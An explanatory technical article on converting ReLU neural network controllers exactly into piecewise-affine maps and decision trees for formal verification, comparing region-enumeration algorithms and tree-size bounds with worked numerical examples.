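# Rewriting ReLU Networks Exactly as Piecewise-Affine Maps and Decision Trees

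## What is a ReLU network when it is written out region by region?

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies an activation function, which is a fixed function of one variable, to each entry of the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network bends only where the input to some ReLU crosses zero. These boundaries divide the network's input space into regions, and within each region the network is affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant. One can therefore write the whole network exactly as a list of regions with one affine formula for each, which is called a piecewise-affine (PWA) map.

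The rewriting is most useful for small networks that act as controllers. A controller reads the state x of some physical system, which engineers call the plant, and returns a control input u. The aircraft collision-avoidance controller ACAS Xu, an example in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), holds five ReLU networks and runs one of them at each control step; each network turns five inputs into five scores, one per possible manoeuvre. Other networks imitate a slower controller. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, study networks that approximate model predictive control, a scheme that solves a constrained optimisation problem afresh at every step. Their plant is linear, with x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k). Feeding the network's output back into the plant gives the closed loop

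x(k+1) = A x(k) + B N(x(k)),

where N is the network.

A verifier has to prove a property of every trajectory of this loop. The starting states form a continuum, so no number of simulations can cover them all. Safety means that no trajectory from a stated set of starting states ever enters a forbidden set. Another property is that every trajectory reaches a target set, perhaps within a deadline. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, call a controlled system stable if it converges to the goal state from every starting state in some region around the goal, called the region of attraction. Their test cases include a cart that must keep a pole upright, where safety means that the pole never tilts past a given angle.

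Some of these proofs require checking only a single step. Karg and Lucia look for a set of states where the network returns only permitted inputs and from which one step of the loop always lands back inside the set. A trajectory that starts in the set then stays there. But even one step involves the network, which is the hard part to check. García Soto and Prabhakar (2025), in *A Compositional Algorithm for Computing a Switched System Representation*, want the PWA form for this reason. If the controller is affine on each region, the closed loop is a switched affine system, where the next state is an affine function of the current one and the function depends on the region the current state lies in. Control theorists already have many methods for such systems.

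### One affine law for each activation pattern

Take a network with two hidden layers:

u = W3 ReLU(W2 ReLU(W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3.

For a given input x, each hidden neuron is on if its weighted sum plus bias is positive, and off otherwise. The activation pattern is the list of these states, one bit per neuron. The activation region of a pattern is the set of inputs that produce it.

Now fix one pattern. Write the bits of the first hidden layer along the diagonal of a square matrix D1, with zeros elsewhere, and do the same for the second layer with D2. Multiplying a vector by D1 keeps the entries of the neurons that are on and wipes out the rest. For inputs with this pattern, ReLU does the same thing, so D1 and D2 can take its place:

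u = W3 D2 (W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3.

Nothing nonlinear is left. Multiplying out gives u = K x + c, with

K = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1 and c = W3 D2 (W2 D1 b1 + b2) + b3.

A deeper network only adds more factors of the same kind. Robinson, Rasheed and San (2019) carry out the same step in *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks* by setting the matrix rows of inactive neurons to zero. The formula is equally useful for networks that are not controllers. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025), the network is a barrier certificate, a function of the state used to prove that trajectories stay out of the unsafe set, and it too becomes one affine function per activation pattern.

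The formula K x + c holds only for inputs that produce the given activation pattern. These inputs satisfy a set of linear inequalities in x, one per hidden neuron, though many may be redundant. For the first layer, each entry of W1 x + b1 must be positive if its neuron is on, and zero or negative if it is off. For the second layer, the same conditions apply to the entries of W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2. Together, the inequalities define a convex polyhedron, possibly without some of its faces, because the inequalities for active neurons are strict.

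An input satisfies all the inequalities for a pattern exactly when it produces that pattern, even though the second-layer inequalities assume the first-layer pattern. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, show this by going through the layers in order. The weighted sums of the first layer do not depend on any pattern, so its inequalities hold exactly when its neurons are in the prescribed states. When they hold, the affine formulas for the second layer give its true weighted sums, and the same argument applies to each later layer. A pattern whose inequalities have no common solution never occurs. A linear program, which optimises a linear function under linear inequalities, can test for that.

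The D1 in the second-layer inequalities also explains the shape of the partition. A first-layer neuron switches along a straight line, or a hyperplane when there are more than two inputs. A second-layer neuron switches along a line that is straight inside each first-layer region but may bend where it enters the next. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) call these boundaries "bent hyperplanes" in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*.

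### A controller with four regions

The smallest interesting case has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

u = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The rows of W1 are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the output weights are (1, −1), and all biases are zero. When both neurons are on, D1 is the identity matrix and K is the first row of W1 minus the second, or (0, 2), so the law is u = 2·x2. This law applies where x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 > 0, a wedge around the positive x1 axis. When only the first neuron is on, the second row drops out and u = x1 + x2. When only the second is on, u = x2 − x1. When both are off, u = 0.

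| First neuron | Second neuron | Region | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | u = 2·x2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | u = x1 + x2 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | u = x2 − x1 |
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | u = 0 |

The point (3, 1) lies in the first region, where the formula gives 2·1 = 2. Computing the network's output directly gives the same value, 4 − 2 = 2.

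The first two regions meet along the half-line where x1 = x2 and both are positive. There the second law, x1 + x2, equals 2·x2, so the two laws agree and the function has no jump. The laws of any two neighbouring regions agree on their shared boundary, because the regions differ in the state of some neuron whose weighted sum is zero there, and that neuron outputs zero in either state.

The same function as a decision tree:

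```
x1 + x2 > 0 ?
├─ yes: x1 − x2 > 0 ?
│       ├─ yes: u = 2·x2
│       └─ no:  u = x1 + x2
└─ no:  x1 − x2 > 0 ?
        ├─ yes: u = x2 − x1
        └─ no:  u = 0
```

Each test compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold, so this is an oblique decision tree. An ordinary tree tests one input at a time, so with finitely many horizontal and vertical cuts it can only approximate the diagonal x1 = x2 with a staircase.

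The example also shows why a region's description must include the inequalities from inactive neurons. Karg and Lucia correctly define a region as the set of states with a given pattern, but their explicit list of half-spaces includes only those from active neurons. For the second row of the table, that list would give the whole half-plane x1 + x2 > 0, half of which belongs to the first row, where the law is different.

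When this controller runs in closed loop, each row of the table becomes one mode of a switched system, x(k+1) = (A + B K) x(k) + B c. In the last row K and c are both zero, so the plant runs without control in that region and its dynamics depend only on A. This is easier to see in the table than in the network's weights.

### Activation regions and affine pieces

Each activation region in this example has its own affine function, but different regions can share the same one. The network ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) equals x1 everywhere, a single affine function, yet it has three activation patterns: one for positive x1, one for negative x1, and one for x1 = 0, where both neurons are off and the region has no interior.

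An affine piece is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network is one affine function. Pieces depend only on the function the network computes, while activation regions depend on the weights that compute it. Hanin and Rolnick show that, up to boundaries, every piece is a union of activation regions. They describe two ways regions merge. A whole layer may switch off, so that differences between patterns in earlier layers no longer reach the output, or two neighbouring regions may happen to have the same affine function. For typical weights the second is rare, and most activation regions lie in different pieces. Activation regions are always convex, but pieces may not be.

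Much of the literature uses "linear region" to mean either an activation region or an affine piece, and Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in use. One of their examples is a network with two inputs and six hidden neurons that computes max(−x2, min(0, −x1)). It has seven activation regions, five of which have an interior, but only three affine pieces, where the function equals 0, −x1 and −x2 respectively. The −x2 piece is a 225-degree sector, which is not convex, so a list of convex polyhedra needs at least four entries to describe the function.

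Published region lists can contain more entries than the network has regions. García Soto and Prabhakar list eight regions for a controller with two ReLU layers of two neurons each, and three of the eight share the same law. But their printed weights divide the plane into only five sectors. The extra entries don't make the list incorrect. They come from ties, where a neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero and the point belongs to both the "on" and the "off" half-plane.

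### Which networks qualify

The argument works for any network whose parts are all affine or piecewise affine. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) shows that this includes leaky ReLU (which gives negative sums a small slope instead of zero), convolution and max-pooling. Skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, also qualify. Smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid allow only an approximation, except at the very end of a network, where they can be applied to the output of each region's affine map.

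### Exact conversion and distillation

Exact conversion describes the same function in another form, so the output is the same for every input in the stated domain, at least in real arithmetic. Distillation also turns a network into a tree, but it fits the tree to samples of the network's behaviour. In VIPER, a distillation method by Bastani and colleagues, the network labels a set of visited states with the actions it would take. A standard learning algorithm fits a tree to those labels, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. The tree then runs in the simulator, the network labels the new states the tree reaches, and the cycle repeats.

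The resulting trees are small, with under 1,000 nodes in the experiments. The method is sound if the tree replaces the network in service, because a proof about the tree is then a proof about the controller that runs. If engineers verify the tree but deploy the network, the proof does not directly cover the deployed controller.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled the networks controlling a team of five simulated drones into decision trees. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of held-out samples. They also derived a general bound on the network's probability of failure, which adds the probability proved for the tree to the rate of disagreement times the number of steps. With 2.1% disagreement over 200 steps, the added term alone is 4.2, so the bound is uninformative because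 no probability exceeds 1. Farooq and Iqbal instead simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of episodes, against 0.3% for the verified model, and the drones captured every target in 48.2%, against 43.8% for the model. The collision result is reassuring statistical evidence but not a proof about the networks, and Farooq and Iqbal state that they verify an abstraction.

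Agreement can be much lower. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a controller for switching power-grid connections into a tree with 100 leaves, which matched the network's first choice in 78.3% of test states. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, consider how to measure the quality of a distilled model an open problem. They instead convert the network exactly into a tree, use the tree for verification and keep the network at runtime. This is sound because an exact tree and its network never disagree.

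Someone distilling a network can cap the tree at 100 leaves and accept the errors, but an exact description has to be as long as the function requires. A network with n hidden neurons has 2^n conceivable patterns. The controller above has four, all of which occur, while a network with 30 hidden neurons has more than a billion. An exact description may therefore be exponentially long, and whether it is practical for a given controller depends on how many of those patterns occur for some input.

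## How are all the regions of a network found?

In principle, one can find every region by solving one linear program (LP) for each conceivable activation pattern and keeping the patterns whose inequalities have a solution. This is infeasible even for a single ACAS Xu network, whose 300 neurons give 2^300 conceivable patterns. Sampling random inputs and recording their patterns takes little compute, but it misses small regions. Practical algorithms avoid checking most of the patterns whose inequalities have no solution. Some split the input space one neuron at a time, some move from each region to its neighbours, and some track the corners and edges of the partition instead of its inequalities.

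### Splitting the input space layer by layer

Robinson and colleagues start with a single region, the whole input space, and take the first-layer neurons one at a time. Each neuron switches on or off at a hyperplane w·x + b = 0. For each region found so far, a linear program checks whether the hyperplane passes through it. If so, the region splits in two, with w·x + b > 0 added to the inequalities of one part and w·x + b < 0 to those of the other. If not, the region lies entirely on one side and stays whole.

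After processing every first-layer neuron, the algorithm computes the affine formulas for the second-layer weighted sums in each region. It then repeats the splitting inside each region, using the hyperplanes that apply there. If none of these hyperplanes crosses a region, the region stays whole, but its affine map still changes. After the last layer, the remaining regions are the activation regions that have an interior.

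This can work even when there are far too many patterns to list, because later neurons only subdivide existing regions. Every region at an intermediate stage therefore contains at least one final region. If the network ends up with R regions, no intermediate stage has more than R, and a network with N neurons needs at most N·R intersection tests. Robinson and colleagues converted a network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons, trained to predict the motion of a pendulum, and found 116 regions. The bound for this network is 2,320 tests, compared with more than a million conceivable patterns. The algorithm skips every pattern that starts with a combination of states the first few neurons cannot be in.

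Robinson and colleagues reduce the number of tests further by storing the splits in a binary tree. A hyperplane that misses a parent region also misses every region inside it, so one LP on the parent replaces many on the regions within it. In their measurements, the time to split a layer was roughly proportional to the number of regions. Adding inputs made each LP larger but barely changed the time per region, which suggests that the number of LP calls matters more than their size. Their largest network had 31,835 regions and took about a minute on a six-core desktop, or roughly two milliseconds per region. They stopped at four inputs because the number of regions grew too fast.

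Splitting one region does not affect another, so different processors can work on different regions. Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024) built their method around this in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, and again found that run time grew linearly with the number of regions. They consider parallel hardware essential for anything beyond toy networks.

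Robinson and colleagues process all regions through one layer before starting the next, so they must hold every region of the current layer in memory and have no finished regions until the last layer. *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (2024) describes a recursive search that fixes the state of one neuron at a time and follows only the branches with a non-empty region. If such a search follows each branch to the end before trying the next, it needs memory only for the current branch. It also finishes regions one at a time, so it can stop as soon as one violates the property under test.

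### Composing the layers in any order

García Soto and Prabhakar convert each layer separately and then combine the results. For one layer, ReLU(Wx + b), they start with the whole input space as a single region with the affine map Wx + b. They then take each neuron in turn and split the regions by whether it is on or off. Where it is off, they set its row of the map to zero.

Combining two layers means going through all pairs of regions. Suppose the earlier layer has the law Ax + b on a region P, and the later one has the law Cy + d on a region Q. The inputs in P that the earlier layer sends into Q form the region

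R = {x in P : Ax + b lies in Q},

and the combined law on R is CA x + Cb + d. Pairs with an empty R drop out.

Their worked example has two states, two hidden neurons and two outputs. The outputs also pass through ReLU, and all biases are zero. The weights are

```
W1 = [ 0.7  −0.7 ]      W2 = [ 0.86  −0.5  ]
     [ 0.7   0.7 ]           [ 0.5    0.86 ]
```

Each layer by itself divides its input plane into four regions. Let P1 be the first-layer region where both hidden neurons are on, so that x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 ≥ 0. The hidden outputs there are z = W1 x, and the matrix A1 is simply W1. Let Q2 be the second-layer region where the first output neuron is off and the second is on:

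0.86·z1 − 0.5·z2 < 0 and 0.5·z1 + 0.86·z2 ≥ 0.

Its matrix C2 is W2 with the first row set to zero.

Substituting z1 = 0.7·(x1 − x2) and z2 = 0.7·(x1 + x2) turns the two conditions on z into conditions on x:

0.252·x1 − 0.952·x2 < 0 and 0.952·x1 + 0.252·x2 ≥ 0.

Together with the two inequalities of P1, they define the region R12. Its law is u = C2 A1 x, where

```
C2 A1 = [ 0      0     ]
        [ 0.952  0.252 ]
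```

The point (2, 1) lies in this region. The hidden outputs there are 0.7 and 2.1, the weighted sums of the second layer are −0.448 and 2.156, and the network returns (0, 2.156). The matrix gives the same second entry, 0.952·2 + 0.252·1 = 2.156.

The sixteen possible pairs give only the five regions mentioned earlier. The second output neuron has positive weights and the hidden outputs are never negative, so its weighted sum cannot be negative. That rules out two of the four second-layer regions, and P1 pairs with each of the other two. In the other three first-layer regions, at least one hidden neuron is off. Each of these regions maps to a half-line or a single point, and the second layer does not divide it further.

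García Soto and Prabhakar timed the method on randomly generated networks:

| Layers | Possible patterns | Regions found | Converting single layers (s) | Composing them (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 8 | 0.0005 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 2,048 | 13 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1.05 million | 205 | 0.02 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 8.39 million | 10 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 33.6 million | 6,519 | 0.02 | 18.1 |
| 5 | 268 million | 12,787 | 0.02 | 138 |

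Run time depends far more on the number of regions than on the size of the network. The three five-layer networks are similar in size, with pattern counts that correspond to 23, 25 and 28 neurons, yet composition took half a second for one and more than two minutes for another. The network with 8.39 million possible patterns had only 10 regions and finished much sooner than the smaller network with 205 regions.

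However, the time taken depends less closely on the number of regions than it does for splitting. The network with 6,519 regions took only one and a half times as long as the one with 205, and the network with 10 regions took about fifteen times as long as the one with 13. A likely reason is that composition spends time on every pair it tries. A layer of seven neurons with seven inputs can have 128 regions of its own, and the outputs of the earlier layers may never fall in most of them. Splitting from the input onwards never creates those unreached regions, which is why the bound of N·R tests holds for splitting but not for composition.

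In return for the extra work, the layers can be combined in any grouping, because function composition is associative. With four layers, one processor can combine layers 1 and 2 while another combines 3 and 4. If an engineer later retrains only layer 4, this balanced grouping requires two new compositions, while a grouping that starts from layers 3 and 4 and then adds layers 2 and 1 in turn requires three. For L layers, the number of repeated compositions grows like log L in a balanced grouping and like L in a lopsided one. Reusing results requires keeping the intermediate forms in memory, and no region of the full network is available until the last composition.

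### Marching from region to region

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) instead builds one complete region at a time. The algorithm evaluates the network at a starting point to get an activation pattern and writes down that pattern's inequalities, one per neuron. It then finds the region's facets, the flat sides that separate it from its neighbours.

Most of the inequalities contribute no facet because they are redundant, meaning the others already imply them. To test an inequality a·x ≤ b, the algorithm removes it and solves an LP that maximises a·x subject to the remaining inequalities. If the maximum is at most b, the inequality is redundant and the algorithm leaves it out; otherwise, the algorithm restores it.

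R12 in the example above has four inequalities. Two of them, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and 0.252·x1 − 0.952·x2 < 0, confine x to a wedge between the lines x2 = 0.265·x1 and x2 = x1, where both coordinates are positive. There, x1 + x2 and 0.952·x1 + 0.252·x2 are also positive, so the other two inequalities are redundant. R12 therefore has two facets and two neighbours.

The algorithm enters a neighbouring region by flipping the neuron that defines the shared facet. The facet on the line x1 = x2 belongs to the first hidden neuron, so this neuron switches off. The other three keep their states, but the algorithm must recompute their inequalities. With z1 = 0, the weighted sum of the first output neuron becomes −0.5·z2, or −0.35·(x1 + x2), so its boundary moves to a different line.

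Occasionally one step flips several neurons. For example, if a second-layer neuron has no bias and its only input is a first-layer neuron with a positive weight, both switch off along the same line. Vincent and Schwager prove that only neurons whose boundary coincides with the shared facet can change state, and they give a rule for setting the new states.

The algorithm adds each pattern it has not seen before to a queue, takes the next one and repeats the process until the queue is empty. The regions fill the domain without gaps, so a chain of facets connects any region to any other and the algorithm reaches them all.

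The number of steps depends on the number of facets. Gaines and Bi proved in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) that, for almost all choices of weights, the average region has at most 2d facets, where d is the number of inputs. The bound holds for any width and depth, although a single region may exceed it. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so its regions have at most ten neighbours on average, and many of the steps lead to regions already found.

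Finding those few facets takes the most computation. In the worst case, the algorithm solves one LP per neuron in every region, which for ACAS Xu means 300 LPs per region to identify about ten facets. Vincent and Schwager first enclose the region in a box and discard the inequalities that hold everywhere in the box, which can remove up to 90% of the redundant ones. The computation per region still grows with the number of neurons. Their largest example is a single ReLU network that chains together a model of a runway camera, a steering controller and a model of a taxiing aircraft. Finding its 93,298 regions took 44 hours, or about 1.7 seconds per region.

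Marching needs little working memory. Once a region is complete, the algorithm can move the region's inequalities and law to disk. It only has to keep the activation pattern in memory, at one bit per neuron, so that it can recognise the region later.

The march can also stop at any time. Vincent and Schwager tested whether ACAS Xu networks ever output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Two networks did, and marching found an unsafe region in 0.01 seconds, while a layer-by-layer method that represents regions by their faces took 6.7 and 5.5 seconds. Two other networks were safe, so the march had to cover the whole domain. This took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as the face-based method. The march also takes longer to find an unsafe region that is far from its starting point.

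### Tracking corners and edges

Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, points out that splitting regions repeats the same work. With D inputs, 2^(D−1) regions typically share each edge of the partition. When a new neuron's boundary cuts that edge, region splitting has to detect the cut separately for each of those regions. Berzins therefore stores only the corners and edges, each once.

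We can illustrate the procedure with the four-region controller from the previous section, u = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), on the rectangle with x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2.

1. The first neuron's weighted sum, x1 + x2, equals 3 at the corner (1, 2) and −1 at (1, −2). The signs differ, so the boundary crosses the right-hand edge.
2. The sum is affine along the edge, so linear interpolation gives the exact crossing point, (1, −1). The left-hand edge gets a new corner at (−1, 1) in the same way.
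3. A new edge joins the two new corners, because both lie on the border of the same polygon.
4. The second neuron, x1 − x2, changes sign along three of the current edges. This adds corners at (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0), and two new edges connect them.

The result has nine corners, twelve edges and the expected four regions. The same method works for deeper layers. Every edge lies within a single region of the earlier layers, where the next neuron's weighted sum is affine, so interpolation remains exact.

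To recover the regions, the algorithm records the sign of every neuron's weighted sum at each corner. Both sums are zero at (0, 0), and replacing each zero with a plus or a minus gives the sign patterns of the four regions that meet there.

This method evaluates the network at many points and compares signs instead of solving LPs. Graphics processors do this quickly, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of corners. The running time of Berzins's implementation grows slightly faster than that because it sorts. On a consumer graphics card, it handled millions of corners and edges in seconds.

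Memory is the main constraint, because the GPU has to hold all corners and edges at once. A ten-dimensional input box has 1,024 corners before the first neuron cuts it, and Berzins considers the method impractical above eight inputs even for small networks. The method also can't produce finished regions early, because any later neuron may still cut an edge.

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler method that works for two inputs or a flat slice through a space with many inputs. It draws a layer's switching lines inside each region, computes where they cross, and reads off the polygons as closed loops in the resulting graph. With n lines, the amount of computation grows as n². Berzins's method was about 20 times faster on the two-input networks he compared, partly because SplineCam builds its graphs on a CPU.

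A larger network need not have more regions, but SplineCam takes longer to find each one because the region's affine law involves all the weight matrices. In a slice through the input space of a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and about eight million parameters, SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds, or about a millisecond each. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions, or 0.4 seconds each.

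### Marching inside each parent region

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), the fastest of these tools for producing full lists of inequalities, combines splitting by layer with marching. It first marches across the regions that the first layer creates. Each region then becomes a separate task, in which a processor marches across the second-layer regions inside it without crossing its outer walls. The third-layer regions are found the same way inside each second-layer region, and so on.

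Two processors cannot reach the same region because their territories do not overlap, so they don't need a shared list of visited regions, which would slow down a parallel march. The search outputs each region as it finishes it, so it can stop at the first violation.

Hyperlyve also replaces most of the redundancy LPs. After it steps across a facet, it solves one small LP to find the centre and radius of the largest ball that fits inside the new region. If the radius is practically zero, the region has no interior and the algorithm skips it. Otherwise, it passes the centre and the region's inequalities to Qhull, a standard convex-hull program, which returns all the facets and corners in one calculation.

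Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with RPM and with Relucent, Gaines and Bi's own program, which also walks from neighbour to neighbour, on a 64-core processor with a limit of one hour:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions | RPM (s) | Relucent (s) | Hyperlyve (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 640 | 236 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
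| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 77.6 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 940.2 |

On ACAS Xu, Hyperlyve was about 150 times faster than Relucent and 44 times faster than RPM. RPM was faster on the two networks with fewer than a thousand regions, where Hyperlyve still took between four and five seconds. The table also shows that a network with more neurons can have far fewer regions to find. L-Index has 640 neurons and only 236 regions, while Rejoin has fewer neurons and more than six million regions.

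Qhull's advantage depends on the number of inputs. With m inequalities and p inputs, its worst-case computation per region grows like m^⌊p/2⌋, which is proportional to m for two or three inputs but to m⁴ for eight. Yarbrough and colleagues expect that with enough inputs, finding the facets by testing the inequalities with LP, as Vincent and Schwager do, will again take less computation.

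## How does a network become a decision tree, and is the tree exact?

The layer-by-layer algorithm in the previous section already produces an oblique decision tree. The root is the whole input space, each split divides a region by the sign of one neuron's weighted sum, and each leaf is a final region with an affine map. The published conversions all use this tree but differ in which branches they build, which determines how long the conversion takes and whether the result is exact.

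### One test per neuron

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) builds the tree one neuron at a time. The root tests whether the first neuron's weighted sum is positive, and each additional neuron in the first layer adds one level. These tests are the same on every branch because a first-layer sum depends only on the input.

In the second layer the tests start to differ. Each branch has by then fixed the state of every first-layer neuron, which gives the matrix D1 from the first section. The second-layer sums are

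W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2,

which is affine in x, so each neuron again gives a linear test on the original input. Since D1 varies from branch to branch, so do the weights of the test, and the algorithm has to recompute them from the earlier answers. The same step repeats for each later layer, and the leaf stores the final law K x + c.

Aytekin trained a small network to imitate y = x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. It has one input and two hidden layers of two neurons each, with leaky ReLU. With a single input, every test reduces to a threshold on x. The first neuron switches at −1.16 and the second at 0.32. The thresholds of the other two depend on the branch:

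| Branch after the first layer | Third neuron's test | Fourth neuron's test | Leaves an input can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0.32 | x > 1 | x < −0.1 | 2 |
| −1.16 ≤ x < 0.32 | x > 0.54 | x < 0.11 | 2 |
| x < −1.16 | x > 0.39 | x < −0.38 | 1 |
| x < −1.16 and x ≥ 0.32 | x > 0.52 | x < −0.7 | 0 |

The full tree has 2^4 = 16 leaves, but inputs can reach only five. In the second row, x is below 0.32 and therefore cannot exceed 0.54, so only the fourth neuron's test divides the interval. The conditions in the last row contradict each other, which makes all four leaves below it empty. Removing the empty leaves and the pointless tests gives a much smaller tree:

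```
x < −1.16 ?
├─ yes: y = −3.67·x − 3.22
└─ no:  x < 0.32 ?
        ├─ yes: x < 0.11 ?
        │       ├─ yes: y = −1.00·x − 0.12
        │       └─ no:  y = 2.37·x − 0.50
        └─ no:  x > 1 ?
                ├─ yes: y = 3.47·x − 2.83
                └─ no:  y = 0.55·x + 0.09
```

Neighbouring laws agree at the thresholds up to rounding. At x = 1, for instance, both give 0.64.

Without this pruning, each hidden neuron doubles the number of leaves, so a network with N hidden neurons becomes a tree with 2^N leaves. Aytekin points out that a first layer of 64 neurons already produces 2^64 branches, or about 1.8 × 10^19.

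Other architectures need more tests. Monke and colleagues handle max-pooling by comparing every pair of entries in each pooling window, which takes six tests for a two-by-two window. A recurrent network, which feeds its own output back in at the next time step, needs one tree level for each neuron at each time step. Aytekin extends the equivalence to every activation function, but concedes that the result may not be useful for smooth ones such as tanh, because each node would need infinitely many children.

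### One leaf per activation region

An algorithm can avoid the empty leaves by splitting on a neuron only where a linear program finds inputs on both sides of the neuron's boundary, as Robinson and colleagues do. It records the neuron's state without adding a test where all the inputs fall on one side.

The resulting tree has exactly one leaf per activation region. Along the path to a leaf, every neuron's state is fixed, either by a test or because only one state is possible, so all inputs that reach the leaf share one activation pattern. Two inputs with the same pattern also get the same result at every test, so they end at the same leaf. No leaf is empty, because the algorithm splits only when both sides contain inputs.

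The tree is therefore not much larger than the list of regions. A binary tree with R leaves has R − 1 tests, and no path has more tests than the network has neurons. The tree for y = x² has five leaves and four tests, with at most three tests on any path.

A few regions have no interior, such as the set x1 = 0 for the network ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1). Some implementations give each of these regions its own leaf, while others assign its points to a neighbouring leaf. Both produce the same output, because the network is continuous and the neighbouring leaf's affine map therefore has the same value at those points.

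### Controllers that choose an action

Many learned controllers score each of a few possible actions, and the system takes the one with the highest score. Chang and colleagues extend the tree to this case. Their example has two inputs, x0 and x1, and one hidden neuron, which outputs ReLU(x1). The scores of the three actions are 0.001, 0 and ReLU(x1).

The first split is the usual one, at x1 = 0. For x1 ≤ 0 the scores are (0.001, 0, 0), so action 1 wins everywhere on that side. For x1 > 0 they are (0.001, 0, x1). No neuron is left to split on, but action 1 wins for very small x1 and action 3 for larger values. The algorithm therefore adds a split where these two scores are equal:

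```
x1 > 0 ?
├─ no:  action 1
└─ yes: x1 > 0.001 ?
        ├─ no:  action 1
        └─ yes: action 3
```

In general, once each neuron is either active or inactive throughout a region, the algorithm looks for two actions that each have the highest score somewhere in that region. It splits the region along the hyperplane where their scores are equal, and repeats this until one action has the highest score throughout each part. Each leaf then stores that action instead of an affine map.

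With these extra splits, the number of leaves can differ from the number of activation regions. Here two regions give three leaves. Two of the leaves choose action 1, so the single test x1 > 0.001 would describe the same controller. A later section covers such merging. Ties also matter more than they do for an affine output, which is continuous and so has the same value whichever side of a boundary a point is assigned to. The chosen action jumps at x1 = 0.001, so the tree matches the network there only if both break ties by the same rule. In this example, Chang and colleagues take the lowest-numbered action.

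The resulting tree is called a soft decision tree because each node passes its weighted sum through a sigmoid and compares the output with 0.5. The sigmoid exceeds 0.5 exactly when the sum is positive, so each node still tests whether its sum is positive.

### Is the size polynomial?

Chang and colleagues present their conversion as practical because the number of nodes grows polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer. The proof starts from a standard result: n hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space into at most

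S(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A first layer of n1 neurons therefore creates at most S(n1, d) regions. Inside each of them, the n2 neurons of the second layer also switch along hyperplanes, which contributes a factor of at most S(n2, d), and so on for later layers.

The choice among m actions adds another factor. Each comparison of two scores rules out one action, so a path needs at most m − 1 comparisons, and each activation region splits into at most 2^(m−1) leaves. Altogether, the number of leaves is at most

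S(n1, d) · S(n2, d) · … · 2^(m−1).

For a fixed number of inputs d, S(n, d) grows like n^d. With L hidden layers of equal width n, the bound grows like n^(d·L). This is polynomial in the width, but the exponent grows with both the number of inputs and the number of hidden layers, and the bound is exponential in the number of actions. The theorem holds these other quantities fixed, although the paper's introduction mentions only the width.

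One of their test networks shows how much this matters. It controls MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three actions. Changing one quantity at a time changes the bound as follows:

| Network | Upper bound on leaves |
|---|---|
| As tested | 1.1 million |
| 64 neurons per layer instead of 32 | 17 million |
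| Ten actions instead of three | 143 million |
| Three hidden layers instead of two | 592 million |
| Four inputs instead of two | 6.9 billion |

All of these are far below the 2^64 leaves of the tested network's unpruned tree. But doubling the width multiplies the bound by about 15, while doubling the number of inputs multiplies it by more than 6,000. Consistent with this, trees for CartPole, the pole-balancing task with four inputs, grew faster in the experiments than those for MountainCar. Every conversion still finished within a minute, and checking the trees was up to 21 times faster than checking the networks.

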